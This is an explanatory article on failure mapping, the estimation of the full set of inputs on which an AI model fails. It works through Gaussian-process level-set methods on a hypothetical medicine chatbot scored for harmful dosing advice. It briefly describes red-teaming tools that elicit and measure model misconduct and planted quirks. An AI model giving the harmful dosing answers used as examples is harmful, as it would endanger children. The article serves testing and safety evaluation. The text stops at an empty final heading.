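# Estimating the full set of inputs on which an AI model fails

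## What a map of failures is and what it needs

Failure mapping means estimating the whole set of inputs on which an AI model goes wrong, when testers can try only some of the possible inputs. Most of its tools come from statistics and engineering, where people faced the same problem with slow simulators of physical systems. Testers of AI models usually have a narrower aim, which is to find individual inputs that make the model misbehave and pass them to whoever repairs it.

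Suppose testers ask a chatbot whether a child can take a common painkiller, and they vary the child's age and the dose. Each version of the question is an input described by those two numbers. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) scores each reply for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a clear danger to the child). Approving a large overdose for a toddler would score close to 1. The testers count any score of 0.5 or more as a failure.

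They can now ask whether any version of the question makes the chatbot fail, how often the versions do, and which ones do. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars have standard names for three tasks. Falsification searches for any input that makes the system fail, most-likely-failure analysis searches for the failure most likely to occur in operation, and failure probability estimation estimates the overall chance of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) takes this list from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). Identifying which inputs fail is not a separate task on the list, but the 2023 paper's goals for its method include characterising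 the entire set of failure regions so that developers can find a model's weaknesses.

Tools for language models divide in a similar way. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs from the AI company Anthropic. Petri, which addresses the first question, explores a model's behaviour broadly and finds instances of misconduct. Bloom, which addresses the second, generates many scenarios around one behaviour the tester has chosen and measures how often it occurs. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

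### The failure region

Write x for an input and f(x) for its score. The function f is the score function. Nobody knows it in advance, and the only way to learn its value at x is a query, which means running the target model (the system under test) on x and scoring the result. If the model answers the same prompt differently from run to run, f(x) can stand for an average. Write λ for the threshold, here 0.5. The failure region is then

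{x : f(x) ≥ λ},

the set of all inputs whose score reaches the threshold. Statisticians call it an excursion set or a superlevel set, and the two terms mean the same thing. If f were the height of the ground, the region would be all the land at or above a given altitude, and its edge would be a contour line. Level-set estimation is the business of choosing queries so as to sort the inputs into those above the line and those below it.

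The failure rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, that lie in the region. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments*, define a system's probability of failure in this way, as the volume of the excursion set under a known distribution of inputs. They calculate that plain random sampling needs about 50,000 runs to estimate a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. At a minute per run, this takes about 35 days. It produces a single estimate of the failure rate and about 100 failing inputs scattered over the input space.

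A list of failing inputs is weaker evidence about the failure region than it looks. Suppose the chatbot approves a dangerous dose for a four-year-old and a larger one for a nine-year-old. The two failures may be the ends of one long region, or two isolated pockets with sound advice between them, so we can't tell from the list whether the chatbot would fail for a six-year-old and a dose in between. Nor can we tell what happens beyond the known failures, such as at still larger doses or for older children. Adding entries may not help much either, because of how search methods find them. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the drawback of falsification is that the search tends to converge on a single failure, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the rest of the space unexplored.

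The most obvious use for the failure region is repair. A developer who knows that the failures cover high doses for children under six can write training examples for that area, then check whether the region has shrunk or only moved. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of benchmarks, arguing that they record when a model fails but not why, and so cannot reliably guide improvement. Its method sorts errors by cause rather than by where they lie among the inputs, so it is more a related method than an example of failure mapping.

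A map also shows differences between models that don't appear in their failure rates. If a new version of the chatbot fixes the errors about toddlers but introduces as many about teenagers, its failure rate stays the same. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped three language models and found sharply different patterns of vulnerability. Vulnerability was close to universal in Llama-3-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B it was fragmented, with failures concentrated in certain areas, and in GPT-5-Mini the scores stayed under a hard ceiling. A developer would treat the first two models quite differently even if their average scores were the same.

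A map that assigns a probability of failure to every input also lets a tester bound the expected number of failures among inputs nobody has tested. For example, if each of 10,000 untested questions has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a failure, the expected number of failures among them is at most ten. This bound is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it, but a tester with only a list of failures can report no more than that the search stopped finding them.

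### Where the probabilities come from

Predicting the scores of untested inputs from those of tested ones requires a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run. The usual choice is a Gaussian process. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines this in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. For the chatbot, each version of the question has one random variable, its unknown harm score. A bell curve at each input represents what the tester believes about that score. The scores are correlated, so learning one shifts the curves for the others.

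Before any test, the tester has to supply two things. One is the prior mean m(x), a first guess at the score of every input, often a single constant. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), which sets the covariance between the scores at x and x′, or in plainer words how far a surprise at one input should carry over to the other. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²),

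where s is the standard deviation of the first guess and |x − x′| is the distance between the inputs. The number ℓ is the length scale, roughly how far one must move before the score can change much. Two inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three length scales it is 0.01. An illustration in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has inputs at 5 and 10 on a line: with a length scale of 0.1 their values have essentially no correlation, while with a length scale of 10 they are highly correlated (0.88, by the formula).

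Now the tests come in. Let X be the inputs tested so far, y their observed scores, K the table of kernel values between every pair of tested inputs, I the identity matrix, and τ² the variance of the noise in the scoring. The updated prediction for any input x has a posterior mean μ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x):

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m(X))

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x)

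The term y − m(X) lists the gaps between the observed scores and the first guesses. Each gap shifts the prediction at x according to how strongly the kernel links that test to x, and the inverted matrix gives less weight to noisy tests and to tests that largely duplicate one another. The second line subtracts the uncertainty removed by the tests from the initial uncertainty. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind method for evaluating generative models, uses the same two formulas with the severity of a language model's errors as the score.

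With a single noise-free test and a constant prior mean, the formulas need no matrices. If r is the correlation between x and the tested input, and y₁ is the observed score, then μ(x) = m + r(y₁ − m) and σ(x) = s√(1 − r²). Suppose the first guess for every dosage question is m = 0.45, with a standard deviation of s = 0.125, and one tested question scores 0.7. For another question about one length scale away, r = 0.6, so its predicted score becomes 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.6 and its standard deviation falls to 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1.

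*CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space* (Friedli, Gautier and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability that the second question lies in the failure region as Φ((μ(x) − λ)/σ(x)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Before the test, this probability was Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.34. After one bad answer nearby, with μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, it is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. For a question three length scales away, the same test raises the probability only from 0.34 to 0.35.

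The 0.84 expresses the tester's uncertainty about one fixed score. It does not mean that the chatbot would give a harmful reply in 84 runs out of 100. The probability depends on both the prediction and the standard deviation. If μ stays at 0.6 but σ is 0.4, the probability drops to 0.60. A query rule, the formula that picks the next input to test, typically uses both μ and σ.

For a fixed kernel, as Rasmussen and Williams point out, the posterior variance depends on which inputs were tested, not on the results. An alarmingly high score therefore raises the predictions around it without making the surrogate less certain there. If the chatbot is far more erratic about infants than about older children, the posterior standard deviation σ will not reflect this unless someone changes the kernel.

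The other is sensitivity to the length scale. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fitted it with the wrong length scales. At 0.3, the uncertainty grew rapidly away from each data point. At 3, the best fit raised the noise level to 0.89 and explained the data as a slowly varying function under a lot of noise. In a failure map, a length scale that is too short leaves most of the space near the initial guess, because each test affects only the estimates close to it. A length scale that is too long seems worse to methodical testers, because the fit can treat a small pocket of dangerous replies as noise. One can choose the length scale that makes the observed scores most probable, and in the textbook example this method finds the right one. But it uses only observed scores, so it cannot detect a pocket that no test has hit.

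### Two ways for a map to be wrong

Turning probabilities into a region requires a cut-off. Friedli and colleagues start with 0.5, which includes an input exactly when μ(x) is at least the threshold λ and gives each input the smallest chance of being misclassified. Some inputs will still be misclassified. A false alarm is an input inside the estimated region whose true score is below the threshold, and a missed failure is an input outside it whose true score reaches the threshold. Shekhar and Javidi (2019), in *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, judge an estimate by the symmetric difference between the true and estimated regions, which contains all the false alarms and missed failures.

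For the medicine chatbot, that sum would hide the most important difference, which is that a false alarm wastes some repair work, whereas a missed failure may reach a parent. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018) shows how to account for this difference. If false alarms have a weight of δ and missed failures a weight of 1 − δ, the rule with the lowest expected loss includes every input whose probability of lying in the region exceeds δ. If a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, δ is 0.1. A question with μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1 then goes on the map because its probability is 0.16, even though its predicted score is below the threshold.

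Zanette and colleagues recommend a high δ where human safety is at stake. This is sound advice for a map of safe settings, where the dangerous error is to include a point wrongly. A map of failures needs a low δ instead, because the dangerous error there is to omit a failure. Huang and colleagues include every input with μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ, so raising β makes the region more inclusive. A cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 1.28.

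Both errors are defined only relative to a space of inputs that somebody chose. The chatbot's map has axes for age and dose. If a parent mentions that the child has already taken another medicine, the question falls outside the map, and even a perfect map of ages and doses would not show whether the chatbot answers it correctly.

The distribution over that space is a separate choice. It doesn't affect which inputs fail, but it changes the failure rate and how much each error matters. Failures might fill a tenth of all combinations of age and dose and still occur in one real conversation in a thousand, if parents mostly ask about ordinary doses. When a language model writes the tests, the distribution can shift unintentionally. Gupta and colleagues had several models run the same scenarios on chatbots with a planted quirk and on ordinary ones. For one quirk, the two kinds of chatbot scored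 about 6 points apart on the ten-point scale when most of these models ran the scenarios, but 1 point apart when GPT-5 did. Gupta and colleagues ask users to always cite a Bloom figure together with the configuration that produced it.

Everything a surrogate adds to the raw test results depends on the assumption that similar inputs get similar scores, which is built into the kernel. Testers can measure similarity in years for ages and in milligrams for doses. For free text, they commonly use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A useful map also requires enough queries to reduce the uncertainty across the space the testers chose, and for free text each query requires a reply from the model and a verdict from the judge.

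## Choosing the next test: cosmological parameters and lake monitoring

Testers can run only a limited number of queries, so it matters which input they try next. The standard methods for choosing it were developed by people whose tests took much longer than a chatbot takes to reply. Most of the basic ideas come from two papers, one about the early universe and one about algae in a lake.

The cosmic microwave background is radiation left over from the early universe, and its temperature varies slightly across the sky. At least seven parameters shape this pattern, including the densities of ordinary and dark matter. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) wanted to find the full set of parameter values that fit satellite measurements of the pattern. Each query meant choosing seven numbers, running a simulator for about three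 minutes to get the pattern such a universe would show, and adding up the squared differences between that pattern and the one estimated from the data. Parameter values with a small enough total formed a 95% confidence region. Unlike in a failure map, the region of interest is where the score stays below a threshold, but the boundary is just as hard to find.

The score is the squared error rather than the confidence level, which is zero for most parameter values and would have made a poor fit look the same as a terrible one. The squared error keeps growing as the fit gets worse, so a surrogate can use it to estimate how far away the boundary is.

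### The straddle rule

Before each run, the program drew a set of random candidates (2,000 in the cosmology study), rated each one with a query rule and simulated the one rated highest. Bryan and colleagues tried several rules. One picks the candidate that the surrogate is most likely to put on the wrong side of the threshold. If p is the probability that the candidate's true score is above the threshold, the chance of an error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Ranking by entropy, a common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, gives the same order. With either rule, a search that has found a point near the boundary keeps testing around it and neglects the rest of the space. Picking the candidate with the largest σ(x) avoids this, but puts many tests at the edges of the space and in areas that are plainly on one side of the threshold. Ideally one would calculate how much each possible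 test would improve the whole map, as later work on nuclear fuel storage tries to do, but Bryan and colleagues considered this intractable for their kind of problem.

Their own proposal, the straddle rule, tests the candidate with the highest value of

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − λ|.

The first term favours inputs where the surrogate is uncertain, and the second penalises inputs whose predicted score is far from the threshold. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where a 95% interval runs from μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ. If the straddle score is positive, this interval contains the threshold, and the score is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the interval.

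Take the medicine chatbot again, with λ = 0.5 and three untested questions, A, B and C. The testers have already repeated a fourth question, D, many times, and its score seems to lie right at the threshold.

| Question | μ | σ | 95% interval | Chance of misclassification | Straddle score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.001 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
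| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.49 to 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The straddle rule tests B. A rule based on variance alone would test C, which is probably safe. A rule based on misclassification alone would go back to D, although another run there would teach the testers almost nothing. Nobody needs to test A, because the whole interval is above the threshold. (The interval for C extends below zero, which a harm score cannot do. A Gaussian process has no built-in floor.)

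Bryan and colleagues then counted how many tests each rule needed on functions whose true boundary they knew. A rule had to place 99% of points on the correct side of the boundary for the functions of two inputs, and 95% for the function of four.

| Rule | Winding boundary, 2 inputs | Function with jumps, 2 inputs | 4 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
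| Variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 | 1,621 | 1,210 |
| Misclassification × standard deviation | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The paper concludes that straddle outperforms previously published methods, which slightly overstates the results. On the function of four inputs, the older method of multiplying entropy by variance needed slightly fewer tests than straddle, although the gap is well within the spread between runs. Combining closeness to the threshold with uncertainty clearly helps, but the exact formula seems to matter less.

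In the cosmology study, the straddle search used 603,384 simulations, roughly a tenth of the 5,613,300 in an earlier study that had laid a grid over the parameters. It also put more of its runs where they were useful. It placed 16,055 points in the region around the accepted model of the universe, where the grid had 2,118. In another region, with much higher densities of matter, it placed 5,488 points and the grid had none. A tester of AI models should probably care more about this last result than about the reduction in simulations, since more than five million evenly spread tests had missed a whole region. The comparison somewhat favors the straddle search, because it could start from several hundred thousand random simulations left over from earlier work, which were also used to set the kernel.

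### Sorting the points of a lake

The straddle rule came without any theory or stopping rule. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) supplied both in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*. One of their examples was algal bloom, which can harm other life in a lake and is indicated by a high concentration of chlorophyll. An autonomous boat had taken 2,024 chlorophyll measurements on a vertical slice through Lake Zurich. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process to these measurements and treated its values at 10,000 grid points as the true concentrations. The task was to find every grid point with a concentration above 1.3 units, using as few measurements as possible.

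Their algorithm starts with every point undecided and repeats four steps:

1. For each undecided point, compute the confidence interval μ(x) ± √β σ(x), where β controls how cautious the search is.
2. Keep only the part of this interval that overlaps with all earlier intervals for the same point, so that the range of possible scores can only shrink.
3. Label the point "above" if the low end of the remaining range is greater than λ − ε, or "below" if the high end is at most λ + ε. The tolerance ε is the size of error near the threshold that the user will accept. If neither condition holds, the point stays undecided.
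4. Measure the undecided point with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of its remaining range, and update the Gaussian process.

The search ends when no point is undecided.

With √β = 1.96 and ε = 0.05, the algorithm labels question A "above". The tolerance allows either label for question D, and the algorithm chooses "above" because it checks that condition first. B and C remain, with ambiguities of 0.34 and 0.19, so the algorithm tests B next because it is more ambiguous. Suppose B scores 0.69, and this raises the prediction for C from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers its standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.25. The new interval for C runs from −0.19 to 0.79, but the algorithm keeps only the part that overlaps the old interval, which ended at 0.69. The remaining range is −0.19 to 0.69, so the ambiguity of C is still 0.19, compared with 0.29 if the algorithm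 had used the new interval alone.

Keeping old bounds makes sense only if they were right. Labels are permanent in this algorithm, so if a badly chosen kernel produces an interval that is too narrow early on, a dangerous question can be labeled "below" and no later test will change that. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) presents a similar method and suggests a variant that lets excluded points back in when the confidence intervals are narrow enough to risk such errors.

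### What the theorem promises

Gotovos and colleagues proved a guarantee for the algorithm under three main assumptions. There is a finite list of n inputs. The true score function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose kernel the tester knows. And the noise in each measurement is independent and Gaussian, with a known variance. The user picks an acceptable probability of error δ, and the caution parameter at step t has to be

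β_t = 2 log(nπ²t² / 6δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the search ends with every input on the correct side of the threshold, except perhaps some whose true score is within ε of it. This guarantee covers all inputs at once, so if the assumptions held for the chatbot, a tester could rule out hidden pockets of seriously bad advice anywhere on the map. The kernel assumption is the hardest to accept, because similar prompts may not always fail alike. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) point out in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* that smooth kernels blur sudden jumps in a score.

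Leaving aside the exact constant, the search needs at most the smallest number of queries T for which

T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ C / ε²,

where C depends on the noise. The new quantity γ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T noisy tests could reveal about the score function if the tester placed them as informatively as possible. In the notation used earlier for Gaussian processes, it is the largest value of

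½ log det(I + K/τ²)

over all choices of T inputs, where K again holds their kernel values and τ² is the noise variance. If scores vary smoothly, tests on neighbouring inputs largely repeat one another, and γ_T grows slowly. If every input were unrelated to every other, each new test would add as much information as the last. Then γ_T would grow in proportion to T, the left side of the condition would not rise, and the guarantee would be useless until the tester had gone through the whole list.

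The proof relies on β making the intervals wide enough that, with probability 1 − δ, all of them contain the true scores at every step. Each test of an ambiguous input yields some information, and γ_T caps the total, so the ambiguity of the chosen inputs has to shrink at a rate of about √(β_T γ_T / T). The algorithm always chooses the most ambiguous undecided input, so once that input's ambiguity is below ε, every other undecided input's is too, and all of them can be labelled. Because of the square root in the rate, halving ε requires roughly four times as many queries.

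Such a strong guarantee requires wide intervals. For the lake's 10,000 points, at the hundredth measurement and with δ = 0.05, the formula gives √β ≈ 6.6, so the intervals are more than three times as wide as those of the straddle rule. Gotovos and colleagues called their bound fairly conservative and used √β = 3 in their experiments, which the theorem therefore didn't strictly cover.

Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, show the multiplier's effect in a small example with one input and 20 tests. With a multiplier of 1, the search only tested places where the predicted score was already near the threshold. With 10, it spread its tests almost evenly, as if there were no threshold. They propose drawing a new β at each step from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The multiplier then averages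 about 1.25 and doesn't have to grow with the number of tests or inputs. In their experiments, this did as well as existing methods or better.

However, it has a weaker guarantee, which is that the expected loss, averaged over all inputs, goes to zero. An input's loss is zero if it is classified correctly and otherwise equals the distance of its true score from the threshold. A small region of inputs with very harmful replies barely affects this average.

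### Comparisons on the lake, and tests with unequal costs

On the lake data, the 2013 algorithm and the straddle rule had about equal F1-scores, and both clearly beat sampling by variance alone. The F1-score combines the share of the reported region that is correct with the share of the true region that the search found (1 is perfect). Gotovos and colleagues got the same ranking on a map of internet servers around the world, where the region was the servers that took more than 200 milliseconds to respond. Bogunovic and colleagues repeated the lake comparison on a coarser grid with a threshold of 1.5, averaging over 100 starting points, and the two methods were again close together and ahead of variance sampling.

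The tie is expected, because a point's ambiguity equals its straddle score if one skips the intersection of intervals and sets √β to 1.96. The 2013 paper therefore hardly improves the choice of tests and is valuable mainly for its theorem and stopping condition. The lake was also an easy case, because its "true" values came from a Gaussian process and were bound to be smooth.

Measuring one point at a time is slow when tests can run in parallel, as they can with a chatbot. Taking the 30 points with the highest straddle scores worked much worse than choosing them one by one, because the 30 tended to cluster in one place. Gotovos and colleagues avoided this by updating the uncertainty after each choice, before any result was available, which is possible because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the results. With batches of 30 chosen this way, their algorithm was only slightly less accurate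 per measurement. Batching helped the boat even more, since choosing one point at a time took over six times the travel distance that batches did to reach an F1-score of 0.95.

Some tests also take more effort than others. Truncated variance reduction, the method of Bogunovic and colleagues, chooses tests one step ahead. It computes how much a test at x would reduce the variance over all undecided points, ignores reductions beyond a current target, and divides the result by the effort of testing x. For the boat, they measured effort by distance and depth. Their method reached a higher F1-score with much less effort than the 2013 algorithm, which ignores effort, often by keeping the boat in one place and measuring at several depths.

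In another experiment, on an artificial function, the search could choose among three levels of measurement noise, with assigned costs of 2, 10 and 15 from noisiest to most precise. It used noisy measurements at first and precise ones later, and it did better than the 2013 algorithm restricted to any single level. Testers of language models have a similar choice if they can use either a quick classifier or a panel of doctors as the judge.

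### More dimensions

The lake map and the chatbot's map of age and dose each have two dimensions. A realistic description of a prompt needs many more, which weakens the theorem's guarantee. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, the known bound on the maximum information gain grows like (log T)^(d+1). Ignoring constants, T = 1,000 gives about 330 for d = 2 and 1.7 billion for d = 10.

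That second number is too large to be a realistic amount of information from 1,000 tests. Even if all the tests were on unrelated inputs, the gain could not exceed (T/2) log(1 + 1/τ²) for a kernel scaled to a variance of 1. This limit is about 2,300 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. So in ten dimensions, the bound is far weaker than the one we get by assuming no similarity between inputs.

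The bound on the number of queries has the same problem. With this kernel, the theorem's condition becomes T/(log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε², for a different constant C. Even if the right-hand side is only 1, T has to reach about 5,500 in two dimensions, and about 10²⁰ in ten, before the condition holds for all larger T. Nobody will run that many tests, so the guarantee has no practical use.

The method may still work when the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The straddle search worked for the cosmologists in seven dimensions, although it took several hundred thousand simulations. Language model testers might manage that many cheap calls, but not if a doctor has to read each reply.

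A more mundane problem is the list of inputs itself. A grid with 100 values per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten, and the 2013 algorithm has to compute an interval for each of them. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, avoid the grid by searching the continuous space for the input that maximises

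σ(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − λ|).

With ε = 0.1, this gives B a value of 2, C 0.75, A 0.33 and D 0.2, so B is again the next test. The ε in the denominator is there to stop the search from getting stuck on inputs like D.

They tested the rule on six problems with two to six dimensions, and it was the most accurate on all of them. One problem involved a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They distorted the images in four ways (scaling, rotation and two kinds of shear) and looked for all combinations of distortions under which the network's error rate stayed below 4%. The gain there was modest because the region was in one piece. The rule did best on artificial functions whose regions consisted of many small islands covering less than 8% of the space, where other methods tended to concentrate on one boundary and miss the rest. This is encouraging for failure maps, since dangerous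 behaviour may well be similarly scattered. But the new guarantee still requires T/γ_T to be large, so the dimension problem remains. The guarantee also applies to any one input at a time, not to the whole map at once.

*High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) went up to 1,000 dimensions. Its method keeps dozens of small boxes, called trust regions, each with its own Gaussian process. At every step, a box moves to the point inside it whose score seems closest to the threshold. The box grows if the predicted scores inside it fall on both sides of the threshold, and shrinks if they don't. When a box gets too small, the method discards it and places a new one using the straddle rule on a global surrogate.

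This method had the best F1-score, averaged over the run, on six of eight problems with 10 to 1,000 dimensions. The ordinary straddle rule found almost none of the region on the two problems with 1,000 dimensions. In a space that large, nearly every input is far from every test, so σ(x) is large and almost the same everywhere, and choosing by straddle score is much like choosing at random.

However, on one of the 1,000-dimensional problems the new method ended with an F1-score of about 0.42. The region there made up 20% of the space, so labelling every input as part of the region, without running a single test, would score 0.33. The straddle rule did best on the problem with the rarest region, a 124-dimensional vehicle design task where only 3.3% of the space was above the threshold. A tester of a fairly safe chatbot would also expect rare regions. The new method was slow too, taking about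 16 hours on a 200-dimensional problem where straddle took 19 minutes. Its theoretical guarantee covers only inputs outside the boxes, and it again contains the maximum information gain. The surrogates also used length-scale settings suited to high dimensions, which amounts to assuming that the function is simpler than its number of inputs suggests.

### Knowing when to stop

In principle, the 2013 algorithm stops once every input has a label. In *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) tested a common version of this condition, without the tolerance ε, on three test functions with 400 candidate points each and on measurements of silicon ingots for solar cells. The search usually ran out of budget before meeting the condition. Some points have true scores almost exactly at the threshold, and when measurements are noisy, a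 search can keep testing these points forever.

Their alternative labels each input as above the threshold, below it, or too close to call, meaning within ε/2 of it. For each input x, r(x) is the smallest of three probabilities: that the score is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it is more than ε/2 away. The next test goes to the input with the largest r(x). The probability that every label is correct is at least 1 minus the sum of r(x) over all inputs, so the search stops when that sum falls to 0.01. Like the 2013 theorem, this guarantee relies on the Gaussian process describing the scores well.

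For the chatbot, with ε = 0.1, r for question D falls to about 0.01 because its score is almost certainly in the band from 0.45 to 0.55. A contributes 0.001, B 0.40 and C 0.09. The sum is about 0.51, so a map of these four questions has at least a 49% chance of being entirely correct, and testing should continue.

In the experiments, this rule stopped the search at about the point where the F1-score levelled off. The choice of query rule made little difference, and none clearly beat sampling by variance, which had clearly lost in the lake comparison. The studies differ in several ways, so it's hard to say why their results differ. One possible reason is noise, since Bogunovic and colleagues ran their lake comparison without any. Another is that Ishibashi and colleagues re-estimated the kernel after every test instead of fixing it beforehand. Noisy results and a re-estimated kernel both seem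 closer to what a tester of language models would face.

The stopping rule tends to require more tests than necessary, as Ishibashi and colleagues acknowledge. With 10,000 inputs, r(x) has to average one in a million for the sum to fall to 0.01. They leave continuous and high-dimensional spaces to future work.

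## A cautious map of safe settings: nuclear fuel storage

The F1-score, used to rank the methods on the lake data, gives equal weight to points wrongly included in the region and points wrongly left out. It would be poorly suited to judging a map of safe ways to store plutonium, because mistaking a dangerous arrangement for a safe one could cause an uncontrolled chain reaction, while the opposite mistake loses the operator some storage space.

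When a neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The neutron multiplication factor, or k-eff, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows by itself when k-eff is above the critical value of 1 and dies out when it is below 1. IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, estimates k-eff with a slow simulator that uses random sampling, so the results are noisy.

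Two studies turned this into a mapping problem with two inputs. In *Quantifying uncertainties on excursion sets under a Gaussian random field prior*, Azzimonti, Bect and colleagues (2015) varied the mass of plutonium powder and the logarithm of its concentration, and counted storage as safe when k-eff was at most 0.95. In *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016) varied the density of plutonium oxide and the thickness of the water, and used a limit of 0.92. Both limits are below 1, which leaves some margin in case the simulator is slightly wrong. That margin doesn't cover settings nobody has simulated, for which the operator depends on a surrogate.

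### Reporting a set that is itself uncertain

The 2015 study started from only eight simulator runs. Many different k-eff functions agree with eight results, and a Gaussian process makes it possible to draw such functions at random. Each draw has its own boundary between safe and dangerous settings, so each is one possible map. The probability p(x) that setting x is safe is the share of all possible maps in which x is on the safe side. It also has a formula,

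p(x) = Φ((λ − μ(x)) / σ(x)),

which is the formula for the probability of failure with the sign reversed. To report a set, one picks a cut-off ρ and includes every setting with p(x) ≥ ρ.

The Vorob'ev expectation, which O. Y. Vorob'ev introduced in 1984, picks the probability cut-off that makes the volume of the reported set equal the expected volume of the safe region. Take eight settings of equal volume whose probabilities of being safe are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.11. These add up to 5, so the Vorob'ev expectation consists of the five settings most likely to be safe. It includes the setting at 0.45, which is more likely dangerous than safe, to reach the expected volume. A cut-off of 0.5 would include only four settings, which minimises the expected number of errors but underestimates how much of the space is safe.

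Neither set would reassure an inspector. If the eight settings were independent, the chance that all five settings in the Vorob'ev expectation are safe would be only 0.38.

A conservative estimate uses this joint probability. It is the largest set obtainable by varying ρ that lies wholly inside the true safe set with a probability of at least α, usually 95%. It has to be the largest because the empty set always meets the condition. In the example, the two best settings are both safe with a probability of 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97. Adding the third lowers this to 0.941, which is below 0.95, so the conservative estimate contains only the first two. Requiring 95% at each setting separately would have included the third. The gap between the separate and joint probabilities can become very large with more settings. If 20 independent settings are each safe with a probability of 95%, the probability that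 all of them are safe is 36%.

Settings in a real map aren't independent. If the first three settings were so closely related that the third could only be safe when the other two were, all three would be safe with a probability of 0.97 and the third could stay. Neighbouring settings in a Gaussian process are strongly correlated, so a finer grid does not push the joint probability towards zero. But the kernel determines how strong the correlation is, so the size of a conservative estimate depends on the kernel. Azzimonti and colleagues computed the joint probability over many points in the candidate set and adjusted the cut-off ρ until that probability reached 95%.

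They illustrated the difference after ten tests of an artificial function, which takes one input between 0 and 1. The aim was to find where the function exceeds a threshold. The errors below are expected lengths, estimated from 100 random draws.

| Rule | Cut-off ρ | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out | Chance that the whole set is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vorob'ev expectation | 0.393 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.02 |
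| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.07 |
| Fixed at 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.0006 | 0.168 | 0.87 |
| Conservative, α = 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.0001 | 0.187 | 0.95 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.95 nearly triples the safe length wrongly left out, while going on to joint confidence adds only about a tenth more. The conservative cut-off of 0.987 means staying 2.2 standard deviations clear of the threshold, compared with the 6.6 required by the theorem of Gotovos and colleagues for the lake. This comparison is rough, because the problems are different and the theorem covers every step of the search. Still, computing the joint probability directly seems to leave out much less of the safe set than using a general bound.

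With a conservative estimate, the expected dangerous volume in the reported set is also at most 5% of the set's volume, and usually far less. This is because the set has at least a 95% probability of containing no dangerous volume, and otherwise it can't contain more than its own volume.

The settings outside a conservative safe set form a useful failure map. With the same 95% probability, this map contains every dangerous setting, so it has few omissions but many false alarms. A conservative estimate of the failure region gives a second map, which contains only settings that almost certainly fail. The settings between the safe set and this second map can't be classified from the runs so far. Someone deciding where to let the medicine chatbot answer would want the first map, while a developer with a small budget for repairs might prefer the second.

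### Choosing the run that removes the most uncertainty

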